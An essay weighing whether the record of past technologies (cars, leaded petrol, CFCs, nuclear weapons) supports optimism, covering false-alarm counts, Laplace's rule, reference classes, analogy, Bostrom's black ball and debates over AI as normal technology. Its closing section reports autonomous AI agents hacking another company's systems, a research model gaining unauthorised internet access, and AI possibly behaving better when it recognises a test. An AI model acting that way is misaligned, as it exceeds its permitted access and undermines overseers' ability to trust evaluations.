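Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to replace anecdotes with a count. They found 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of acting against a danger that did not exist, and accepted only four as real false alarms.

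Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* explains the method and lists every case. The researchers searched publications for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books that criticise health scares. For each case, they checked the conclusions of international scientific bodies, then those of national agencies, and then the journals.

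An alarm had to meet two conditions to count as false. Regulators must have acted on it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence must also have given "high confidence" that the danger they suspected was not there, which Hansen and Tickner define as 67 to 95 per cent. The entries in their list add up as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain; damage to the ozone layer; second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
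| The evidence is undecided | 32 | Mobile phones; genetically modified crops |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer; the MMR vaccine and autism |
| The accusation considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power; hair dyes |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin; food irradiation; swine flu in 1976; corn blight in 1971 |

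Critics had picked out these cases as examples of overreaction, but the researchers judged that the danger was real in 28 of them, nearly a third.

The figure of four depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. It counts the times regulators acted needlessly, which matters to people who write rules. Someone who tells the coffee story is asking how often people were alarmed about nothing. By that standard the MMR vaccine scare was certainly a false alarm, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 undecided ones as false would bring the total to 47 of the 88. That is too high, because the unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. But the true number of false alarms on the list could be almost anywhere between four and 47.

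Some of the undecided cases have since become clearer, in both directions. In 2023, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA, a chemical that manufacturers long used to make Teflon, as a cause of cancer in humans. In 2024, a large review commissioned by the organisation found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the idea of the study excellent but objected to its criteria for a "real" risk. He complained that the researchers treated deliberately cautious estimates as true values and statistical links as proven causes, and took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. He argued that such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms. Acid rain supports part of his complaint.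 The study lists it as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, but the official American assessment found no known harm to most forests. The study has no category for dangers that were real but much smaller than people feared.

Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try. Their classification of nuclear power is questionable. They argue that people who call fear of it needless ignore radioactive waste and the cost of the electricity. Both are reasonable grounds for not building a reactor, but a high price is not a danger to health, and counting it makes the alarm nearly impossible to classify as exaggerated.

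Even the four accepted cases were not foolish, since a precaution that proves unnecessary can still have been reasonable. In January 1976 a new strain of flu that resembled the deadly virus of 1918 appeared at an American army base, and one soldier died. President Ford's government set out to vaccinate everyone. Officials stopped the programme in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine and 107 cases of a rare nerve disease had been reported, mostly among the vaccinated. Six of the cases were fatal. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible, because a return of the 1918 virus could have killed millions.

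Swine flu and corn blight are also natural hazards, so saccharin and food irradiation are the only false alarms on the list about human inventions.

### Late lessons and early warnings

Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter for the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a European Environment Agency series. The first volume (2001) described warnings that people had failed to act on, including those about asbestos, benzene and CFCs. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary but received no suitable ones, and the volume covered only ignored warnings.

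The two volumes are good evidence that ignoring warnings can be extremely harmful. They cannot show how common such warnings are, because the editors chose cases that had turned out badly, just as the Pessimists Archive chooses scares that now look silly. For the same reason, Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. They compare a search for alleged false alarms with a collection of known disasters, and neither is a fair sample of all warnings.

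To get a fair sample, researchers could take every health warning that a few newspapers printed in a fixed period, before anyone knew the outcome, and then find out what happened to each. The sociologist Allan Mazur did part of this in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), which evaluates fears about the health risks of technology from 1948 to 1971. Even a complete sample would leave out harms that nobody foresaw, such as the damage from CFCs before 1974.

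### When later generations stop minding

A better list would still not settle whether the old critics were wrong, because people can agree about what happened and disagree about whether it was bad. Charles II feared that people would use coffee houses to organise against the government, and his prediction was fairly good. In July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before the crowd stormed the Bastille. Most people now approve of the change the king feared, so they remember his proclamation against coffee houses as a joke.

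Some recent writers argue that the critics behind many famous false alarms were often right about what would change, though they exaggerated how much and missed the benefits. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will weaken people's memories, and few people today can recite an epic poem. Textile workers feared that machines would take their jobs, and the number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from about 240,000 around 1820 to about 40,000 by 1850.

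The argument that critics' warnings came true is strongest for the weavers, whose trade disappeared within a lifetime. It is weaker for the common claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read difficult books. Far more people can read now than when television arrived, and anyone who blames screens has to separate their effect from that of longer schooling, which brought weaker readers into classes that only a few people once attended. A critic's prediction is right only if the change happened and the technology caused it, and writers who make this argument sometimes check only whether the change happened.

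Even where the critic was right on both points, the verdict can depend on whose values we use. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable as a model for *adapted preferences*, which change to fit what is available. Suppose an invention gives a household benefits worth 10 on some scale but ends the evenings when neighbours sang together. People who grew up with those evenings value them at 15, so the invention leaves them worse off by 5. Their grandchildren, who have never sung with the neighbours, value the evenings at 3 and see a gain of 7, and neither generation is mistaken about the facts.

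The fact that hardly anybody wants to go back to life before a technology is weaker evidence for optimism than it seems. People who grew up with the technology would probably approve of it whether or not it had made life better by their grandparents' standards. But their grandparents had also adapted to books, clocks and railways that earlier critics disliked, so their values have no special authority. People also sometimes change their values because they have learned something, not just because they have adapted to their circumstances. For example, they may stop thinking that a trade should be closed to women after seeing women do it well.

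The best evidence comes from people who have known both ways of life and could choose between them. Harms that nearly everyone minds, such as dead children or damaged brains, also avoid most of the problem of changing standards. Leaded petrol, for example, looks bad by the standards of 1925 as well as today's. But even a count of deaths can miss a loss that people have stopped noticing. Mayer Hillman and his colleagues found that 80 per cent of English seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult in 1971, and only 9 per cent in 1990. Far fewer children died on the roads by 1990, which a count of deaths records as an improvement, but part of the reason was that parents afraid of traffic no longer let them out alone.

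## What the cases share and what history can establish

Nobody has a complete list of past technologies, so any lessons have to come from a few well-studied cases. One way to draw them is to look for conditions that helped people correct a harm. The table compares the five technologies on six such conditions. Leaded petrol and CFCs have separate rows because their histories differ so much. The row for rockets covers only nuclear missiles, which pose the largest danger.

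| Case | Harm visible early | Harm arriving in many small pieces | Cause traceable | Substitute available | Someone able to act | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Crashes yes, exhaust no | Yes | Yes for crashes | Not for the car, but safer designs existed | National governments | Yes |
| Social networks | Partly | Mostly | Disputed | Not for one user acting alone | Platforms and governments, with weak enforcement so far | Yes |
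| Nuclear missiles | The danger yes, but the war has not happened | No | Yes | None that rivals have accepted | Only rival governments acting together | Minutes in a crisis, years between crises |
| Leaded petrol | Yes in factory workers, no in children | Yes | Only after decades | Yes | Each government | Yes |
| CFCs | No | Gradual, but worldwide | Yes, from 1974 | Yes, within years | Governments together, and a few manufacturers | Yes |
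| Nuclear power | Accidents yes, effects of small doses no | No, mostly in rare accidents | Yes for accidents | Yes, but often coal | National regulators | Years between accidents, days during one |

Cars, leaded petrol and CFCs are the clearest successes, although it took most of a century to get lead out of petrol. In all three cases, researchers eventually traced the harm to its cause, engineers had a safer alternative, governments had the power to order the change, and the damage built up slowly enough to leave time to act. Seeing the harm early mattered less than one might expect. Nobody noticed the harm from CFCs for more than forty years, yet governments agreed on a treaty thirteen years after the first warning. Car crashes were obvious from the start, but the United States had no national safety standards for new cars until 1968.

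Correction has been harder where one of these conditions was missing. Researchers still disagree about how much social networks harm adolescents, and a teenager cannot replace Instagram on her own while her friends are still there. No government can remove the danger of nuclear missiles by itself, and the harm would come all at once, not in amounts small enough to learn from. The US military fixed the cause of the 1979 false alarm, but a different fault caused another one seven months later. A substitute can also make things worse, as when Germany replaced much of its lost nuclear output with coal.

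It may matter just as much whether a powerful group stood to gain from the correction, a condition the table leaves out. Carmakers needed unleaded petrol, chemical companies could sell the replacements for CFCs, and fire insurers wanted Montreal's wires underground. Car safety fits this pattern less well, because national standards required an act of Congress.

Five cases chosen for their interest cannot establish a general law. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and the table has only six rows, so several explanations would fit it equally well. Some of the answers are also close to circular. For example, thirteen years may look like enough time to act on CFCs only because people did act in time. Asbestos is another reason not to trust the pattern too far, because Britain had a government able to ban it and plenty of time, yet took about a century after the first warning to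 ban the last type.

### Counting successes

Many optimists ignore such conditions and rely on *induction by counting*, inferring that the next technology will turn out well because most past ones did. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the *rule of succession*, which measures the strength of such an inference. Under certain assumptions, the chance of another success after *m* successes in *m* trials is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2). After 20 successes in 20 cases, the chance that the next case fails is 1 in 22.

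Laplace started by treating every possible success rate, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. Every number of successes in 20 trials, from 0 to 20, is then equally likely too. There are 21 of these numbers, so the chance of 20 out of 20 is 1/21. By the same reasoning, the chance of 21 out of 21 is 1/22. Someone who has seen 20 successes in 20 trials should therefore give the next one a chance of 1/22 divided by 1/21, which is 21/22.

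Whether a 1 in 22 chance of failure is worth taking depends on the size of the possible loss relative to the gain. If a success gains *G* and a failure loses *L*, the average result is (21/22)*G* − (1/22)*L*, which is negative whenever the loss is more than 21 times the gain. Suppose someone has made 20 investments and each earned her $1,000. Laplace's rule gives another like them a 1 in 22 chance of failing, so she should refuse it if failure would cost her $30,000.

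The rule holds only if every case has the same unknown chance of success, no outcome affects another, and all success rates were equally likely to begin with. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) describes how critics ridiculed Laplace for using 5,000 years of sunrises to calculate that the odds of the sun rising tomorrow were 1,826,214 to one. But Laplace had immediately added that the odds were incomparably greater for anyone who understood what causes days and seasons. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's earlier work on the same problem, also warned that such calculations assume total ignorance of nature. People are seldom that ignorant about a technology, and what they know about how it works is usually better evidence than a count of past successes.

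The answer also depends heavily on what a person believed before counting. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed starting with a 50 per cent chance that there are no exceptions at all. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, show that the chance of a failure after *n* successes is then 1/(*n* + 2)², or 1 in 484 after 20. The gap between the two methods is wider over a long run, as the chance that the next 21 cases all succeed is 50 per cent by Laplace's rule and 98 per cent by Haldane's. Both use the same 20 successes, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about whether a rule without exceptions is possible.

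Haldane's figure is much more encouraging, but it does not apply to technology, because leaded petrol turned out badly. Once a single failure has ruled out the idea that every technology turns out well, Haldane's method gives the same answer as Laplace's, which is (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2) for *r* successes in *m* trials. With 19 successes out of 20, the next technology has a 20/22 chance of success. The risk of failure is then 1 in 11, and the gamble is unfavourable if the loss from a failure is more than ten times the gain from a success.

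Selection is a more serious problem for the rule. If a list contains only successes because of survivorship bias, 20 successes out of 20 should not change anyone's estimate. Someone who began with Laplace's assumption would still give the next technology a 50 per cent chance of turning out well.

Later mathematicians found a simpler way to state when counting past cases works. Zabell credits the English logician W. E. Johnson and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti with the idea of *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the cases doesn't affect how likely the whole sequence is. A bus driver's 20 safe trips in summer are not exchangeable with her first trip on ice, because we would expect an accident to be more likely on ice. Technologies are probably not exchangeable either if later ones tend to be more powerful or spread faster.

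Past successes can make the next one less likely. If someone draws cards from a pack of 21 that contains one joker, without putting them back, every safe draw raises the chance that the next card is the joker, and after 20 safe draws it is certain. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn criticised the rule of succession with examples of this kind. Nobody knows whether inventions are like this pack, but if they are, the record before the joker appears would look the same as one from a pack with no joker.

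### Choosing the class

Even a fair count needs a group of cases to count, and one technology always belongs to many groups. Suppose that an adviser in 1930 wants to know whether the newly invented CFCs will prove safe for the public. She could count any of these classes and apply Laplace's rule:

| Reference class | Record in 1930 | Chance that CFCs prove safe |
|---|---|---|
| New household conveniences | Suppose 19 safe out of 20 | 20/22, or 91% |
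| Gases already used in refrigerators | None safe out of 3, since ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride can all poison people | 1/5, or 20% |
| Long-lived chemicals that escape into the air | No known record | 1/2, or 50% |

CFCs belong to all three classes, and the arithmetic is correct for each. The third class was the one that mattered, but it had no known record to count. One of its members, carbon tetrachloride, was already adding chlorine to the air, but no one understood the effect on ozone until decades later.

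The *reference class problem* is the difficulty of choosing which group of past cases to use when judging how a new one will turn out. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. This is sensible for car insurance, where a company can compare a driver with thousands of others of the same age in the same city. It helps less with a new technology, because narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the technology itself.

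In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that treating probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies does not avoid the reference class problem, because versions of it affect all the main interpretations of probability. The versions of these interpretations that escape the problem give very little guidance on what our probabilities should be, which makes it hard to see why anyone should act on them. An optimist who says "I just think it's 90 per cent likely to be fine" has avoided choosing a class but has given us no reason to agree.

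Sceptics can choose a convenient class just as easily. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* cites failure rates of 90 per cent for start-ups and 95 per cent for new consumer products, and concludes that most new things are bad. But these products failed because too few people bought them, which tells us little about whether they would have harmed anyone. Leaded petrol, for example, was harmful but sold very well. The essay's objection to using data about one thing to forecast something entirely different is stronger, but it goes too far in calling the record of past technologies "simply irrelevant" to new ones. Driverless cars, for example, still have brakes and can still hit pedestrians, so some of what we know about ordinary cars applies to them.

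### When an analogy carries weight

People who doubt a count often turn to a single comparison, or *argument by analogy*, which infers that two things alike in some respects are also alike in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why counting the similarities doesn't show how strong such an argument is. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but they give his conclusion little support unless they have something to do with life.

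Some similarities even count against the conclusion. Scientists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica and used this to argue that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars. Popularity may work the same way in arguments about technology. Huge numbers of people depend on cars and social networks, which optimists cite as a good sign, but this also makes both harder to change.

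In the 1960s, the British philosopher Mary Hesse developed an account of good analogies that separated the similarities between two things from the connections between the features within each one. Earth and Mars both have moons, which is a similarity. If having a moon helps life to exist, that is a connection within one planet. Hesse thought that an analogy needs a causal connection of this kind, and that the two things must not differ in any feature essential to it.

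Her causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties shared by lightning and the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, such as their colour and their crooked path. Metal points attracted the electrical fluid, so he suspected they would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one. More recently, the philosopher Paul Bartha has proposed looser conditions. The shared features must have a clear connection to the outcome in the known case, whether causal, statistical or mathematical, and no critical difference may stop that connection from holding in the new case.

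John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that each inference depends on a particular fact about the two things compared. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. The points grew and joined the bright part, and he concluded that they were mountain tops catching the sun, as peaks do on Earth at dawn. Norton points out that this inference hardly depends on the resemblance between the Earth and the moon. Galileo could just as well have compared the moon to a head turning in lantern light, where the tip of the nose lights up first. His conclusion depends on sunlight travelling in straight lines and casting shadows on the moon as it does anywhere else.

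Norton also shows that a plausible causal story can mislead. Sound and water waves need something to travel through, so nineteenth-century physicists wrongly inferred that light waves did too. He argues that the remedy is to investigate the facts rather than refine the rules of analogy. Engineers, for example, use measurements of friction in a pipe to predict how much heat it will lose. They tested this analogy and found that it works roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for fluids that flow smoothly.

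Norton's approach gives little guidance when nobody knows whether the two things share the relevant fact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. That is usually the case with a new technology. But all three philosophers would ask whether the features that the past and new technologies share are the ones that produced the outcome.

People say "we adopted seat belts" to suggest that society will fix the next problem too. Several things made seat belts work. Investigators could see how people were getting hurt because there were tens of thousands of fatal crashes a year, and engineers could crash cars on purpose to test a remedy. A belt protects its wearer whatever other drivers do. Governments could make manufacturers fit belts and wait for older cars to wear out, and later they could fine people who did not wear them. Each failure along the way was terrible for the people in one car, but the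 country could still try again.

Seat belts are a good comparison for motorcycle helmets, which share nearly all of these features. If the comparison fails in a particular country, it is probably because the government doesn't enforce the rules. Leaded petrol shares fewer of them, because its effects on children were too spread out for anybody to notice without blood tests. Seat belts are a poor comparison for nuclear missiles. A country's protection from nuclear war depends on what its rivals do, and researchers can't study tens of thousands of nuclear wars a year as they can car crashes. Cars and missiles are both machines that people feared and kept, but those similarities are not why seat belts worked.

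Seat belts still show that a society can greatly reduce a danger it once thought unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes arguments that a conclusion is probable from arguments that it deserves further investigation, and analogies are often meant only as the second kind. The history of seat belts is a good reason to look for a similar remedy for a new danger, but it gives no estimate of the chance of finding one in time.

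### The black ball

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that a good record could end suddenly. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care, and he points out that we cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it.

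Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. After Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, it turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of metal, a battery and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have made people wonder what was being hidden, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method anyway. The few people in the world who would want to destroy a city could then have done it.

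Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Our world is in this condition, which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns. No authority can reliably make countries cooperate when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that some would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now more than a billion people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years.

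Cheap weapons are only one of Bostrom's four types of danger. A technology could also reward whichever country attacks first, or give millions of people a reason to do things that are slightly harmful individually but disastrous in total. The last type is a hidden danger that nobody recognises until it is too late. Crutzen's speculation about coolants made with bromine is the closest example among the cases here, though nobody knows whether the ozone loss would have been bad enough to meet Bostrom's threshold.

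Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and thinks only that nobody should be confident that it is false. The record of past inventions cannot settle it, because the estimated risk depends on what one assumes before looking at the record. Suppose people have made 1,000 important inventions and none was a black ball. By Laplace's rule, there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the next 1,001 will be black. By Haldane's, the chance is only about 1 in 2,000. Haldane's figure is about 1,000 times smaller because he began with an even chance that the urn holds no black balls, and whether it holds any is what people disagree about.

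Many people claim that guns, germs, computer hacking and other technologies are making it easier for small groups to do enormous damage. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that he had not seen anyone show a data series with such a trend for any of them. It is fair to ask for such data from people who say that the danger is already growing. The criticism is weaker against Bostrom's argument, because no trend would precede a discovery like the easy bomb.

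Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, just as lawyers say they make bad law. This objection is stronger, because Bostrom's remedy is extreme too. Bostrom thinks that general protection against a black ball would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, in some scenarios even before the invention. A government with such powers could itself do catastrophic harm, and it would certainly do some harm in every year without a black ball. Bostrom accepts that definite policy conclusions would require weighing other considerations. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines that make it.

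His claim that nobody can put a ball back is also less bleak than it sounds. People still know how to make CFCs and leaded petrol, but almost nobody does. The ban on CFCs worked because making them takes a factory and buyers had alternatives. A ban would do little against a weapon that anyone could make at home. How hard something is to make therefore matters as much as how much damage it could do.

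### Waiting when a choice cannot be undone

If an invention cannot be withdrawn once it is in use, there may be a good reason to delay it even if it will probably turn out well. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth in its natural state. Since development cannot be undone, they showed that preserving the land has an extra value because people can learn more before deciding whether to build. Economists call this *quasi-option value*.

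Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 100, and nobody can reverse it. Going ahead now is worth 20 on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). Suppose also that waiting a year would reveal which outcome to expect, but would reduce either result by a tenth. People would then go ahead only if the news was good, so waiting would be worth 54 on average (0.6 × 90). Waiting is therefore better than going ahead now, even though going ahead now is better than abandoning the project for good. This does not depend on people disliking risk, because the calculation only compares averages.

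Economists measure the benefit of waiting in two ways that are easy to confuse, as Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Quasi-option value is what the information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. In the example, a person who waited and learned nothing would go ahead for an average of 18, so the information is worth 54 − 18 = 36. The other measure, which economists often use for business investments, is how much better it is to wait and learn than to go ahead at once, here 54 − 20 = 34. The two measures differ by 2, the value lost by delaying.

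The argument for delay works only if people can learn something by waiting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three requirements: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Leaded petrol met all three in 1925, since its harm would last for decades and the research the government's committee requested might have revealed that harm. CFCs did not meet the last requirement in 1930, because a year's delay would have taught nobody anything about ozone.

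Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be just as permanent as the benefits it protects. For example, people may die from coal smoke while a country waits for better information about reactors. Delay can prevent learning too, as it probably did when American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the technology's harm would be permanent, its benefits would still be available later, and someone is doing the research in the meantime.

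### What long-run progress supports

The optimist's best reply is to point to the overall result rather than defend individual inventions. Life expectancy at birth was about 30 years in 1800 and is over 70 today. Average income has risen more than tenfold in the last two centuries. Even Bostrom, who worries that a future invention could devastate civilisation, calls the effect of technology so far "overwhelmingly positive". Many of these gains came from cleaner water, vaccines, fertilisers and cheap energy, all of which required new technology, though the gains also depended on governments and schools.

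Life expectancy figures also avoid much of the trouble with tallying benefits and harms, because everyone killed by a car, a coal plant or a batch of bad medicine lowered the average. Even so, it more than doubled. An optimist can therefore cite the figures without settling how many lives horses would have taken or what a car is worth. They leave out nonfatal harms, such as lost IQ points, and disasters that might have happened but didn't. Still, nobody has convincingly reconciled them with the view that technology as a whole has made people's lives shorter or poorer.

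Gains on this scale can justify a general presumption even if nobody can predict how any one invention will turn out. Imagine 1,000 inventions, each with a 95 per cent chance of a gain of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of a loss of 5. The average invention is worth 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7, so the expected total is 700. If the outcomes are independent, the total will nearly always fall between about 620 and 780. A country that allowed all of them would gain far more than it lost, although about 50 would do harm and nobody could say in advance which ones.

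*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* supports this distinction between many cases and one. It argues that statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem when people make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A patent office or a research fund handles thousands of inventions, so a presumption that new things are worth trying may serve it well. Demanding proof of safety for every new bicycle light would be expensive and foolish for such a body.

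The presumption fails when one invention can outweigh all the rest. Suppose a 1,001st invention has a 99 per cent chance of a gain of 1 and a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 100,000. Its expected value is about −999, which lowers the expected total from 700 to about −300. A country that allowed it would still probably be fine, and people would then look back on the warnings as another false alarm. The average gain from the other 1,000 inventions is no evidence of how large or how likely this loss is.

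Long-run progress supports a modest starting point for judging one unusual technology. It is a good reason not to treat newness itself as a danger, and a critic should have to name the feature that makes the technology unlike the ones that turned out well. That feature has to matter, because any technology is unusual if described in enough detail, and people have wrongly said "this time is different" about many of them. A loss that might be huge, sudden or permanent is enough to meet this requirement. The optimist then has to explain why that loss is unlikely or how people would limit it, and two centuries of rising life expectancy does not show either.

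## Artificial intelligence and the argument from history

Bill Gates used to expect AI to follow the path of the car, and in 2023 he wrote that people could manage its risks because "we have done it before". But in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) called analogies with the effects of past innovations "misleading", because people can adopt AI quickly and because it can substitute for human thought.

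Most of this argument is about work. Many observers compare AI to the shift from farms to offices in the United States, when new jobs replaced the old ones. Gates answers that the shift took several generations and that the new jobs needed people who could think. If software does the thinking, displaced workers have fewer jobs to move into. About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, but jobs returned when demand recovered. Gates writes that AI may never cause that much unemployment, but that its effects will not pass with the economic cycle.

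He still expects large benefits. Farmers in poor countries could soon get better advice about seeds, weather and disease than the richest farmers get today. But he told Axios that the good effects were arriving slowly while the bad ones, apart from robots, were "imminent". He thinks a net negative outcome is very likely on the present course.

Gates's point about thought is stronger than his point about speed, because no earlier machine could do such a wide range of mental work, whereas people have adopted other software quickly. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006 and had a billion users six years later. Even so, his reading of history may have changed less than it seems. The 2023 essay excluded any future system that could learn any subject or task, so he may mainly have changed his mind about how soon such systems will arrive.

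Mills (2026), in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, replied that people who invent the future have historically been generally bad at predicting it. If that is right, it is as much a reason to doubt Gates's reassurances in 2023 as his worries in 2026.

### The case that AI is normal

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think history is a good guide. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They compare AI's likely effects to those of the Industrial Revolution, but call it normal because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and because they expect its large effects on the economy to take decades.

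They expect slow change because a new capability affects many people only after researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. If a model learned to read X-rays as well as a specialist, a hospital would still need a product that works with its records, staff who know when to overrule the model, and a rule about who pays when the model is wrong. A better model would do little to speed up these changes.

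Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. This gives companies, professions and governments many chances to intervene and correct problems along the way.

They also think people overestimate how fast AI is spreading because they confuse access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT users gained access to models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent used them on a given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but took about another year to reach 200 million. In a survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

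Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI feels faster than earlier technologies and that they were wrong to dismiss the feeling as a bias. In the 1990s, families waited for computers to become cheaper and learned about the internet at work or at a friend's house before they paid for it. New AI abilities appear overnight in products people already have, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them.

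Kapoor and Narayanan later limited the argument. In May 2026 they explained in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, that slow adoption supports their view of jobs but not their view of misuse. A hacker does not have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. Safety from misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on what they call *resilience*, a society's ability to absorb attacks and recover.

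In *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes the possibility seriously but does not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argued that institutions would set the pace of change but needed serious reform. This position falls well short of presuming that AI will be beneficial, since a good outcome now depends on reforms that have not happened.

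### Use, jobs and attacks in 2026

The financial evidence mostly supports slow diffusion. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who saw no payoff outside the technology industry and no sign of faster productivity growth. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a similar conclusion from a long-running Stanford study, that AI "is not yet paying its way".

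The use of AI can grow much faster than its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Patients would see little change until someone also found a faster way to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor add that competition can cancel out the gains in law and scientific research. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many documents, neither is better off. A lack of measured productivity growth is therefore poor evidence that people are not using AI.

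The evidence on jobs is less settled. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan cited American unemployment below 5 per cent and rising employment in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In August, Gates wrote that AI was already hitting white-collar jobs, though only "modestly".

His evidence is that employment fell among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI but not among their older colleagues. This is not conclusive, because firms that cut back for any reason often stop hiring beginners first. The data are consistent with a gradual change that has begun to hurt one group, which both sides can cite as support.

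The evidence on cyberattacks counts more strongly against the idea that slow adoption leaves time. Gates writes that people have started to use AI for these attacks, which now take far fewer resources. He says the best security experts he knows are scared about the next few years because attackers are gaining new abilities faster than defenders can fix the weaknesses. This assessment rests on the opinion of people he trusts rather than a count of attacks.

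AI also helps defenders, because a model that finds a software flaw for a criminal can find it for the company that has to fix it. But fixing it takes the slow human steps that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which attackers can skip. Resilience therefore depends on how quickly defenders complete those steps.

### What earlier technologies did not do

People who think the past is a poor guide point out that some AI systems act without a person directing each step. Barrett (2026) recalls in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that in July 2026 a swarm of autonomous agents made by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. Cars sometimes fail, but they do not choose where to go, and most of the rules that made them safer, such as licences and speed limits, work because drivers have something to lose by breaking them.

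A second incident weakens the claim that risks arise only when people deploy a product. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. No customers were involved, and none of the later stages that are supposed to slow things down applied.

AI systems are also harder to test than cars were. Engineers can trust a crash test because a car does not behave differently when it is being tested, but an AI system might recognise a test and behave better during it than it would otherwise. If developers cannot rule that out, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

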